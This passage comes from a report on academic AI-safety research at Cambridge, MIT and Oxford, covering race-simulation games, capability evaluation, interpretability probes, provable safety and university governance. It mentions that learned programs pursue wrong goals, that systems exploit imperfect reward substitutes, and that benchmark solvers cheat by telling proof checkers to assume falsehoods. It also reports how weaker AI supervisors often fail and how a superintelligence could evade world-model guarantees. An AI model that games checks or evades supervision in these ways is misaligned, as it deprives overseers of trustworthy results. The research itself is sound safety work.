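1. The teams negotiate, and each chooses up to two policy actions of its own invention, such as passing a law or spying on a rival.
2. Each team decides what AI research to carry out. It may keep this, or its policy actions, secret.
3. The facilitator works out the results of everyone's choices together. These can change a team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power.

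Research unlocks more advanced AI, along with problems, such as disinformation, that the players may try to fix. At the highest level, a team can build either an agent with its own goals or a collection of AI services like the one Drexler proposed at Oxford. Dice then help determine whether the system is safe.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling nearly 200 hours. The players included AI company staff, students, insurers and people from think tanks. At least 39 games included players who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so.

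Across the games, companies tended to put off safety research until they had almost built the most advanced systems. Losing teams often attacked the leader. In the few games where players agreed to slow down or build the final systems together, at least one team usually cheated. Players achieved the best results when they recognised the problem early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strict inspections, but even then the ending usually depended on a roll of the dice.

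In the game, more than one team often reached the most advanced AI on the last turn. Each team rolls separately, and one unsafe system can ruin the ending for everyone. If two teams each have an 80% chance of building a safe system, the chance that both succeed is 64%. Armstrong's model, by contrast, has a single winner, so only one system has to be safe.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this evidence. The three facilitators helped to design the game, ran it, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They also designed the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Their finding that governments usually fell behind therefore partly reflects those rules.

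The game may also teach players the story that Ó hÉigeartaigh has criticised, because it has a last turn, victory conditions and teams that represent China and the United States. None of the in-person games took place in China, and most were in Britain, so the finding that Chinese companies usually obeyed their government is better evidence about what the players and facilitators expected than about China. The game is better for practising difficult decisions than for predicting what governments will do.

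### Testing AI like an animal

A forecast of AI's effects depends partly on what AI can do, which is hard to measure because a program may play Go brilliantly but be unable to do anything else. Researchers at the Leverhulme centre borrowed methods from comparative cognition, in which psychologists give similar tests to different species.

With colleagues elsewhere, they released the Animal-AI Environment in 2019. It is a simulated arena of 40 by 40 units in which a program controls a small round "animal" searching for food. Researchers can add walls, ramps, tunnels and movable boxes to recreate experiments on real animals. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of food that drops behind a wall. An animal that understands that hidden objects still exist should look for it.

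The score starts at 0 and falls by 1/t at each step, where t is the time limit. In a test with a limit of 250 steps, an animal that finds food worth 1 point after 100 steps scores 1 − 100/250, or 0.6. The researcher sets a pass mark in advance.

The first release came with a competition based on 900 tests. The organisers kept the tests secret at first so that entrants could not train programs on them and had to build ones that could handle unfamiliar problems. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), which describes a related environment for an animal with legs, calls the results disappointing. The best programs came close to a human child in only three of the ten test categories: finding food, using an internal model of the world and judging quantities.

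The competition showed how narrow the programs of that time were, but it is a poor guide to current AI. Researchers have since used the arena to test language models that can interpret images. They have also added over 12,000 tests of whether a program can keep track of hidden objects. Voudouris and colleagues hope psychologists will also use the programs to test theories of how real animals think.

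### General scales of ability

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at both the Leverhulme centre and the Polytechnic University of Valencia, has spent years trying to measure the intelligence of humans, animals and machines in comparable ways. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lists his 2017 book on the subject, *The Measure of All Minds*, and a paper he wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others on measuring how general an intelligence is.

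His recent work deals with a basic problem in testing language models. If a model scores 80% on a mathematics test, the score doesn't show which new problems it will solve. The score depends on the test as much as on the model, so it falls if someone adds harder questions.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) therefore rated the questions first. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or understanding other people's minds. Level 0 means the question does not need the ability, and the top level is "5 or above". Each level has three example questions.

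They had the language model GPT-4o use these scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests, which produced 289,944 ratings. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and agreed on their answers. GPT-4o's ratings were close to theirs.

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. To measure one ability, they used only questions that did not demand more of any other ability, and fitted a curve to the model's results. In a simple form, the chance of a correct answer to a question at level d is

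P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>k(d − a)</sup>)

where a is the model's ability and k is how quickly its performance falls as questions get harder. When d equals a, the chance is 50%. A model with an ability of 4.3 would therefore get about half the questions right at that level, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had an estimated ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Repeating the level 5 questions 500 times would have made the test harder and lowered the model's average score to below 40%, but its estimated ability would still have been 4.3.

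The ratings also showed that many tests do not measure what their designers intended. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also required several other abilities. Some tests of reasoning about time contained almost no difficult questions.

Zhou and colleagues next tried to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. They trained a simple statistical program on each question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They compared it with a program that used numerical summaries of the question's words, and with a small language model trained to make the same predictions. The table gives each method's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

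| Prediction method | Familiar kinds of task | New kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings on the scales | 0.839 | 0.810 |
| Trained language model | 0.840 | 0.788 |
| Summaries of the words | 0.805 | 0.740 |

The ratings did no better than the language model on familiar tasks but worked better on new ones, though their score fell to 0.75 on entirely new tests. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training with the ratings took four seconds on a laptop processor, while training the language model took 300 hours on a specialised chip.

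*ADeLe*, an article by Microsoft, one of the project's partners, says the method predicts the performance of models such as GPT-4o with about 88% accuracy. In the 2025 preprint, the 0.88 for GPT-4o is an AUROC, not the share of predictions that were correct.

The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*, and is probably the most substantial recent research from either Cambridge centre. Its scales still need harder questions, because OpenAI's o1, the best model in the preprint, already answered 84% of them correctly and newer models are much stronger. A bigger gap for safety is that the scales measure what a model can do but not what it tends to do. A model that understands people well might use that ability to help or deceive them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that others could extend the method to such tendencies.

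### Stories about intelligent machines

Cave's work on the AI race was part of a wider interest in how stories affect what people expect from machines. He has co-edited books on the history of such stories and on how different cultures imagine AI.

Cave and Dihal (2020), in *The Whiteness of AI*, pointed out that most people see AI as white, in colour, ethnicity or both. They found examples in humanoid robots, virtual assistants, stock photographs and films. They also examined search engine image results for AI. BBC Science Focus' *Racial inequality exacerbated by 'white AI'* reports that every non-abstract result had Caucasian features or was literally white.

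Cave and Dihal argued that artists and designers who want a machine to seem intelligent make it look or sound white because Western culture has long associated intelligence and power with white people. They thought another explanation, that white people design most of these machines and images, was incomplete.

The philosopher Shelley Park published a critical response. In *Race and AI* (2021), Cave and Dihal replied that pictures of AI can vary widely without being diverse. White people and white-looking machines can be heroes, villains, servants or geniuses, while people of colour get a much smaller range of stereotyped roles.

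The search results are good evidence of what the pictures look like, but they do not show how much the pictures affect what engineers build or which laws politicians support. Any claim that stories shape the future depends on that effect, which is harder to demonstrate.

Some of this work questions the ideas behind the older centre. In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) connects the modern idea of intelligence to the history of eugenics and colonialism, when people used supposed differences in intelligence to justify ruling over others. He argues that treating intelligence as a right to dominate encourages fears of superintelligence, because people who expect the clever to rule the less clever will naturally worry about a machine cleverer than they are.

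This may help explain why the fear appeals to some people, but it does not refute the argument for it. Bostrom's argument depends on whether a machine would have a reason to gather resources, which the history of intelligence testing cannot settle. He does not say that intelligent beings deserve power. Still, a centre that studied only technical solutions would probably not have published the criticism.

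### Technical alignment at Cambridge

Cambridge produced important technical research on alignment, but the main group working on it was in the Department of Engineering, outside both centres. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, joined the department in 2021 and supervised several doctoral students in the field.

In one project, Lauro Langosco, Krueger and colleagues trained a program to play a video game in which a coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran straight past it to the end. It could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but it had learned the wrong goal. This kind of failure is dangerous because it doesn't show during training.

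In another, Joar Skalse, Krueger and two colleagues studied what happens when designers train a system on an imperfect substitute for the reward they want. They proved that if there are no limits on how the system can behave, almost every substitute allows some change in behaviour that raises the substitute reward and lowers the real one.

Krueger left Cambridge for the University of Montreal in 2024, after leading the group for about three years. Some related work continues at Cambridge. The Institute for Technology and Humanity lists Adrian Weller, another machine learning researcher in engineering, as a programme director at the Leverhulme centre. Weller is best known for work on making AI systems fair and understandable, which overlaps with alignment but usually deals with more immediate problems.

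The centres themselves contributed mostly by bringing people together. From 2017, the older centre organised conferences for AI safety researchers and specialists in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The conferences helped connect the two fields without creating a permanent research group.

### The centres since the Leverhulme grant

The two centres are now part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which has started to hire university teaching staff. The institute announced six new faculty members across its three centres, including assistant professors of cognitive science and of trustworthy AI. Christoph Winter is an assistant professor of law and AI at the Leverhulme centre. Posts like these are more secure than the short research contracts both centres once relied on, because the holders also teach the university's students.

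The Leverhulme centre's leadership looks less settled. Cave is now co-director of the whole Institute for Technology and Humanity as well as the centre's academic director, according to the institute's *Stephen Cave* page. To cover some of his work, the university advertised for an executive director to work three days a week for one year from January 2026, a post open only to existing staff (University of Cambridge, *Research Professor and Executive Director (Part Time, Temporary Cover) Internal Secondment Opportunity*). Rachel Adams now has that title. Henry Shevlin, one of the centre's associate directors, took a job at Google DeepMind in May 2026, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*.

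It is unclear whether one large donor will replace the Leverhulme Trust, whose ten-year grant to the centre is ending. One of the centre's researchers already holds a fellowship from UK Research and Innovation, the government's main research funder, and Microsoft helped pay for the work on ability scales.

### Whether breadth helped

The range of subjects probably made the Cambridge centres easier to keep. A specialist in law, ethics or psychology can teach many courses for a university, even if interest in superintelligence fades. Researchers can also apply to many funders. Berkeley's center, by contrast, depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, and the Oxford institute had no degree programme that its closure would have harmed.

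The same breadth left little room for alignment research. The centres' best-known projects measure AI, describe it or help people prepare for it, but none provides a method for making a system pursue the right goals. A donor who wanted such a method could reasonably have complained that £10 million had paid for too many other things.

Krueger's case suggests that the centres could not have hired and kept a large technical group even if they had wanted one, contrary to what that complaint assumes. Alignment researchers need computing power, colleagues in machine learning and doctoral students who can program, all of which were easier to find at Cambridge in engineering. The centres could still have funded a second or third alignment post there, so that the research depended less on one professor.

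## MIT's research: from physics to interpretability and provable safety

MIT never set up a centre around Tegmark. What it has is an ordinary professor's group in the physics department, which began by teaching computers to find formulas in data, moved on to studying neural networks, and now also works on mathematical proofs that software is safe. (Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped to develop assistance games at Berkeley, also has a post at MIT, in a different department.)

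### A research group and a separate non-profit

The MIT group writes papers and supervises students, while the Future of Life Institute gives grants, lobbies governments and publishes open letters, such as its 2023 call for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019), which presented the MIT group's first widely known AI program, lists five funders. They include the Foundational Questions Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, but not the Future of Life Institute.

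The Tegmark AI Safety Group, as it now calls itself, works mainly on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work. Its three aims, in increasing order of ambition, are to diagnose whether a system is trustworthy, to make it more trustworthy, and to guarantee that it is.

### Recovering formulas from data

Symbolic regression means finding a formula that fits a table of numbers. Johannes Kepler did this by hand in the early 1600s, and needed four years and about 40 failed attempts to discover that Mars moves in an ellipse. A computer could try every formula, shortest first, but the number of formulas grows exponentially with their length.

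AI Feynman, named after the physicist Richard Feynman, uses physicists' shortcuts. For Newton's law of gravitation, for example, the program receives a table of forces with nine other columns: the gravitational constant G, two masses, and the x, y and z positions of two objects.

1. Both sides of an equation must have the same units. By combining columns into ratios, such as a = m₂/m₁ and b = x₂/x₁, the program cuts the nine variables to six.
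2. It trains a neural network on the table, so that it can estimate the force at positions that the table leaves out. Moving both objects the same distance in the y direction turns out to make no difference, so only the gap between them matters. The same is true of z. Four variables remain: a, b and the two gaps, g and h.
3. The network also shows that the formula is a product of two parts, one containing only a and the other containing b, g and h. The program can now solve each part separately.
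4. The first part is just a. The second, turned upside down, is the polynomial (b − 1)² + g² + h².

Putting the units back gives Newton's law:

F = Gm₁m₂ / [(x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (z₂ − z₁)²]

This took the program about 100 minutes. For many other equations the last step was a brute-force search, which is practical once the remaining formula is short.

Udrescu and Tegmark compared AI Feynman with Eureqa, a commercial program that they considered the best competitor. Eureqa searches for formulas by repeatedly changing and combining the ones that fit best.

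| Test | AI Feynman | Eureqa |
|---|---|---|
| 100 equations from Feynman's physics lectures | 100% | 71% |
| 20 harder equations from other physics textbooks | 90% | 15% |
| Arbitrary formulas from an earlier study | 67% | 49% |

Udrescu and Tegmark adjusted their program while working on those 100 equations, so the perfect score is the least informative. They chose the 20 harder ones only after they had finished, which makes the second row a fairer test. The program did worse on arbitrary formulas because these lack the symmetries it exploits.

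People already knew every answer in these tests. Udrescu and Tegmark looked forward to a computer discovering a useful formula unknown to physicists. *AI Feynman 2.0* (2020) handled noisy data better, but *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) notes that such methods still rely on experts to prepare the data, especially to choose the coordinates.

This work is relevant to AI safety because a neural network is also a function that nobody understands. Someone who could replace it with a readable formula or program would know what it was going to do. On the Future of Life Institute website, Tegmark describes this approach as the best chance of getting advanced AI that benefits people. He would trust a superintelligence only if he could prove it was safe, since even a superintelligence cannot do what is mathematically impossible.

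### Probes for place and time

The group was far from being able to replace a whole language model with formulas, so it looked for individual facts inside one. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers turns every word, or piece of a word, into a list of several thousand numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula for predicting a fact from that list.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places and recorded the activations at the end of each name. They then fitted a probe that estimated latitude as a weighted sum of the activations, with a second set of weights for longitude, and tested it on names they had not used to fit it. Other probes estimated when historical figures had lived, when films and books had come out, and when news headlines had appeared.

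The usual score for such estimates is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The largest model scored about 0.9 for places around the world, while the smallest scored only 0.22 for places within New York City. More complicated, non-linear probes did hardly any better, so the models seem to store the information in a simple, linear way.

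A probe could score highly by picking up on the spelling of place names, without the model having anything like a map. A place whose name begins with "São" is probably in a Portuguese-speaking country. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this possibility by measuring how well spelling alone predicts location. For places in the world and in the United States, spelling accounted for half to two-thirds of the raw score, but the probes recovered 63–77% of what spelling left unexplained. For instance, if spelling alone scored 0.5 and the probe scored 0.85, the probe would have recovered 0.35 of the remaining 0.5, or 70%.

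The main finding therefore still holds, in a weaker form. The New York result does not, because at that scale clues in the names could produce the same scores as a map of the city. Gurnee and Tegmark had found a warning sign themselves, as the probes did only slightly better than chance on a borough they had left out of the training data.

More generally, probes show what someone can read from a model, which may differ from what the model uses. A model might carry information about latitude that never affects its answers. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

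### Probes for truth

Samuel Marks and Tegmark did this in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They used lists of short statements, including 1,496 about which country a city is in, with some true and some false. Their preferred probe was very simple. They averaged the activations for the true statements, averaged those for the false ones and subtracted:

truth direction = average(true) − average(false)

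A probe trained on one subject, such as comparing numbers, often worked on another, such as translating Spanish words. This made it less likely that the probe had merely learned something specific to the first subject.

Marks and Tegmark then showed a model several statements labelled true or false and asked it to label another. Adding the truth direction to the activations for a false statement made the model more likely to call it true, and subtracting the direction from those for a true statement had the opposite effect. They also checked that the probe was not just measuring how likely a sentence was to appear in ordinary text. Among statements containing "not", true ones are often less likely to appear than false ones.

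The statements were short and uncontroversial, and people had already labelled them, so these results don't show that the probe would work as a general lie detector. A model could still mislead someone by choosing which true things to mention. A probe may also have trouble distinguishing truth from common belief when nearly everyone is wrong about something.

### Sudden generalisation

Other members of the group studied how networks learn to generalise. In 2022 researchers at OpenAI reported that a small network learning arithmetic can memorise its training examples, fail on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly get nearly all of them right. They called this "grokking".

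Ziming Liu, Tegmark and colleagues explained it with networks that learned to add. Such a network assigns each number a position in its internal space. If the positions are random, learning that 2 + 5 = 7 does not help the network with 3 + 4. If the numbers are evenly spaced along a line, both sums correspond to the same point, so a network that has learned the first can also answer the second. In their experiments, networks began to solve new sums when the positions became ordered in this way.

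A follow-up study found that the delay depended on the size of the network's weights. A network that starts with large weights memorises its training examples first, and finds the general rule only as training slowly shrinks the weights. Liu and his colleagues used unusually large starting weights to produce grokking in a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, and nearly eliminated it on arithmetic tasks by keeping the weights small.

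The safety concern is that a test halfway through training could miss an ability that appears later. However, these networks were tiny and were trained on the same few examples thousands of times, while companies train language models on much of their text only once or a few times. The results are better evidence about how a rule forms inside a network than about how suddenly a large model might improve.

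### Testing sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what someone has thought of looking for. By 2024 many researchers, including large teams at AI companies, hoped that sparse autoencoders would remove this limit. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of "features":

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f is how strongly that direction is present. There may be tens of thousands of features, but training pushes nearly all the f values to zero for any one piece of text. Ideally, each remaining feature stands for something a person can name, such as French text or a mention of a bridge.

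*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues including Tegmark, tested whether these features help with a practical job, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks such as deciding whether a news story is about a particular subject. If the features pick out concepts, a classifier that uses a few of them should do better than one that uses the raw activations, especially in difficult conditions. The researchers therefore also tested classifiers with very few training examples, classes of unequal size, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

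The autoencoders won on some tasks but had no consistent advantage in any of these conditions. Adding them to a set of ordinary methods and choosing the best method for each task did not improve overall results. In a few cases the features had seemed to reveal something new, such as mistakes in a dataset's labels, but simpler methods could find the same things.

This result was useful because researchers had often judged autoencoders by whether their features looked meaningful. It concerns classification, where someone already knows what to look for, so autoencoder features could still help people notice things they had not expected. But a company that wants to detect a known bad behaviour should probably try a linear probe first.

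The group has had clearer success with narrow questions. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in 2025 that some language models represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a spring, and add them by combining rotations. *Towards AI Safety via Interpretability and Oversight*, a thesis Kantamneni wrote with Tegmark as his advisor, brings together several such projects.

Part of that thesis is about whether a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. Engels, Kantamneni, Tegmark and David Baek tested this in 2025 with four games, rating the AIs with the Elo system used in chess. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent would be expected to win about 91% of the points. With the same gap between the AIs, the weaker supervisor succeeded in 52% of debates but less than 14% of the time in each of the other three games. If supervision fails this often, it is easier to understand why Tegmark wants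 proof that AI systems are safe.

### Provable safety

Tegmark made the case for provable safety in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), written with Stephen Omohundro, whose earlier work had anticipated Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. They proposed running a powerful AI system only with a formal proof that it meets people's safety requirements. Computer chips could block software without such a proof.

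Their proposal depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. An untrusted AI can search for the proof using methods of any sophistication, and people then need to trust only a small, simple program that checks each step. Kleppmann (2025) makes the same point about language models in *Prediction*. It doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again.

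*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) turned the idea into a framework. Its authors included Tegmark, Omohundro, Russell and David Dalrymple, who designed Britain's Safeguarded AI programme. The framework has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that people can check, showing that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right

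Suppose an AI controls a pump that fills a 100-litre tank. The world model is that the pump adds at most 5 litres a minute when it is on, that nothing else adds water, and that a sensor reads the level exactly once a minute. The specification is that the level must never go above 100 litres. A rule between the AI and the pump lets the pump run for the next minute only if the reading is 95 litres or less.

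The proof has two cases. If the reading is 95 litres or less, the level a minute later is at most 95 + 5 = 100 litres. If the reading is above 95, the pump stays off and the level cannot rise. So a tank that starts with 100 litres or less never holds more than 100. The proof works for any AI, including one that tries to flood the building, because it uses only the rule and the world model.

### Can anyone model the physical world?

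The weak point is the world model. If the sensor reads 3 litres too low, the pump may run when the tank already holds 98 litres, and the level can reach 103. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't describe the real tank. Andrew Dickson raised this objection in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety. Engineers can prove things about symbols in a computer, but strong guarantees about the physical world would need accurate models of very complicated things, such as human bodies, and detailed data about their current state.

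Writing the specification may be even harder. A rule like "do not harm anyone" is far more difficult to write down precisely than "never above 100 litres". Russell proposed making machines uncertain about what people want because it is so hard to write down.

Supporters of the framework reply that the world model does not have to be complete. It can allow for more than engineers expect to happen, and it can give probabilities instead of certainties. In the tank example, engineers could assume that the sensor may be wrong by up to 3 litres and stop the pump at a reading of 92 litres. The true level would then be at most 95 litres when the pump stopped, and the original guarantee would hold. Supporters also suggest beginning with narrow jobs, such as managing a power grid, for which engineers already have good models.

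This approach works well against errors that someone has anticipated. It reduces performance somewhat, since the owner can no longer be sure of filling the last few litres, but that is often acceptable. It protects much less against a burst pipe overhead, or a person whom the AI has persuaded to turn on a tap. A superintelligence would be unusually good at finding whatever the model left out, so the approach looks much stronger for limited systems than for superintelligence, which worried Tegmark most.

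### A benchmark for AI-written proofs

Software is a much better place to start, because a program's behaviour is already mathematical. The obstacle has always been the effort of writing proofs. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the correctness proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler itself.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how far AI could reduce this cost. The researchers use "vericoding" to mean having a language model write both a program and a proof that it meets a formal specification. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications, about half of them new. Five of the 13 researchers, including Tegmark, were at MIT, and the rest worked at the Beneficial AI Foundation.

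One task is to write a program that adds two binary numbers. Each number is a list of 0s and 1s with the smallest place first, so 0, 1, 1 means 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. If v and w are two such lists, the specification has two conditions:

1. add(v, w) contains only 0s and 1s.
2. value(add(v, w)) = value(v) + value(w).

A solution can use the addition method children learn at school. At each place, it adds the two digits and the carry to get t = a + b + c, counting a missing digit as 0. It writes down r, the remainder after dividing t by 2, and carries k, the number of whole 2s in t. When both lists run out, it writes down the last carry.

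To prove the second condition, it helps to prove something slightly stronger: from any place onwards, the output is worth V + W + c, where V and W are the values of the remaining digits and c is the incoming carry. If no digits remain, the output is c, which is correct. Otherwise V = a + 2V′ and W = b + 2W′, where V′ and W′ are the values of the digits after this one. If the claim holds for those shorter lists, the output is worth

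r + 2(V′ + W′ + k) = (r + 2k) + 2V′ + 2W′ = (a + b + c) + 2V′ + 2W′ = V + W + c

The claim therefore holds for lists of every length, and starting with a carry of 0 gives the second condition. The first condition also holds because t is at most 3, so r and k are always 0 or 1.

Testing could not establish this, because there are about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> pairs of 64-digit binary numbers, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years to test them all.

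If someone forgot the second condition of the specification in this example, a program that always returned an empty list would pass, because an empty list contains nothing except 0s and 1s. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that an AI had translated badly from another language. They also had to block several ways of cheating, such as telling the proof checker to assume something false, because anything can be proved from a false assumption.

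They gave nine language models five attempts at most tasks, with error messages after each failure. The results varied greatly between three languages for writing verified programs:

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

The headline figures of 82%, 44% and 27% pool all nine models, so they overstate what any single model could do. Most of the tasks also needed fewer than 100 lines of code. The best score on DafnyBench, an earlier benchmark from Tegmark's group, still rose quickly, from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025. In that benchmark, the program is already written and the model only has to help prove it correct.

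Other researchers now use the benchmark. The 2026 thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* uses it as the main broad test.

### Proofs for real software

A year later, AI had moved from short exercises to software that people use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Developers already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned those tests into statements about every possible input and proved them.

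EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for any input under 64 megabytes, each test program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The work took a few weeks. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines. No person could read that much, but nobody has to, because a small proof checker verifies the proofs.

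OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report, puts a typical proof at 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text.

As in the water tank example, the guarantee has limits. It covers only programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and most computers use other processors. Security researchers are working on that gap. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) announced that experts, with the help of AI models, had produced a proof covering a complete program on x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers.

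It matters more that the property is narrow. A library that turned every photograph black would satisfy it, as long as it never crashed. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts asking a model to formalise some code. They accept that the bugs were real, but a process like this does not show that the rest of the code is correct, particularly if the same AI chose what "correct" meant.

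Partial verification can also give people too much confidence. In October 2025 two companies announced a project to verify core parts of SP1 Hypercube, software that lets one computer prove to another that it ran a program correctly. After a bug was found, Gunton (2026) had to explain in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the proofs gave strong guarantees for only certain parts of the system.

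### Proofs about code and the behaviour of AI models

None of this proves that an AI model will behave well. The program that runs a language model is fairly short and mostly multiplies numbers. Someone could prove that it never crashes and always multiplies correctly, but the proof would apply equally to an honest model and a deceptive one. The two differ in their weights, billions of numbers learned in training, and the code contains no description of what those numbers do.

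Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks directly, as Guy Katz and colleagues did in 2017 for networks of 300 neurons each that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. The inputs were quantities such as distance and speed, so the researchers could give an exact meaning to a specification like "if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, do not recommend a sharp turn." Language models are vastly larger, and nobody has a comparably exact definition of misleading a user.

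Proofs about the software around a model are more promising. Suppose an AI agent can spend money only through a program proven never to pay out more than £100 a day. That limit holds whatever the agent is trying to do, much as the rule held for the pump, although the agent could still talk a person into making a payment. With proofs, people also don't need to trust an AI that writes code for them, provided they have checked the specification themselves.

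Tegmark's more ambitious plan is to extract what a network has learned, turn it into an ordinary program and prove things about that program instead. His group tried this in 2024 by training small networks on 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers, and automatically converting the networks into readable code. The method worked for 32 of the tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 failed to solve when asked to write a program. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Progress Towards Quantitative AI Safety* (Lad, 2024), a thesis that Tegmark advised, covers this work. Much of what a language model learns, such as when a joke would be unkind, may not reduce to a short program the way binary addition does.

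## How host universities governed the centres, and why Oxford closed its institute

Tegmark could turn from cosmology to AI without asking MIT to create anything new, because he was already a professor with a research group. A centre funded by grants needs its university's consent far more often. The Future of Humanity Institute needed Oxford's consent to hire a researcher, accept a donation or work with a company, and from 2020 the institute often could not get that consent.

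### What a host controls

The Oxford institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, which handled its contracts and grants.

The faculty had most power over appointments. Sandberg recalls that it was nearly impossible to arrange a senior post for anyone from another faculty's discipline. This was a serious handicap for the institute, which wanted scientists and engineers as well as philosophers. People without a conventional academic career were also hard to hire, and he says this sometimes kept out candidates from under-represented groups. Oxford's pay scales applied to everyone. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, describes a Yale law graduate who did office chores as an unpaid intern and then became a junior administrator, a job that Bostrom says paid "next to nothing" under the university's rules.

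Grants could be held up even after the funder had approved them and the university had accepted them. In one case Sandberg describes, getting a small grant into the institute's account within the faculty took 308 emails, and the institute could not spend any of the money until it arrived. One of the institute's administrators jokingly defined a unit, the "Oxford", as the work of reading and writing 308 emails, which is almost 26 hours at five minutes each. Sandberg doesn't give the size of the grant or explain the delay, and some of the emails may have concerned sensible financial checks. But small grants are hardly worth accepting if a £5,000 grant needs as many emails as a £500,000 one.

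Sometimes the institute never received money it had been offered. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Jan Kulveit led a project there that forecast the spread of the disease. He wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which might have given warning of a second wave, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have gone to outside software engineers, and the extension never happened.

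The faculty had little experience with such arrangements. As far as Sandberg knows, the institute's work with the insurer Amlin was the Oxford philosophy department's first industry collaboration.

Control of premises mattered less but caused a lot of irritation. In 2021 the institute moved into Trajan House, an office building it shared with several effective altruist charities. University rules barred the institute's staff from using the building's nap room. In 2022 the institute also lost the ability to update its own website.

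### Growth on short contracts

The institute preferred to hire on renewable contracts of two or three years. Sandberg explains that Oxford made it practically impossible to dismiss anyone, so a short contract was the only way to take a chance on an unusual candidate. He estimates that the institute offered to keep about 30% of its hires when their first contracts ended.

The institute's short contracts gave Bostrom flexibility, but they also made work for the faculty's administrators, whom he found slow. Just before the pandemic the institute had around 40 staff, as well as interns, summer fellows and visitors. If all 40 had been on contracts of two or three years, between 13 and 20 contracts would have ended every year. Even with 30% of them extended, the faculty would have had to process roughly 9 to 14 new appointments a year to keep the institute the same size. The true figure was probably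 lower, because several senior researchers stayed for more than a decade, but it was still a lot for a faculty that, as Bostrom described it, was used to hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing them 40 years later.

In 2019, some staff drew up a shared list of threats to the institute's survival and voted on the entries. Many people suggested some version of what they later called "administrative headwinds", including a hiring freeze.

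### The freeze and the departures

According to the closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and attributes it to the university, so it is unclear which level of the university made the decision.

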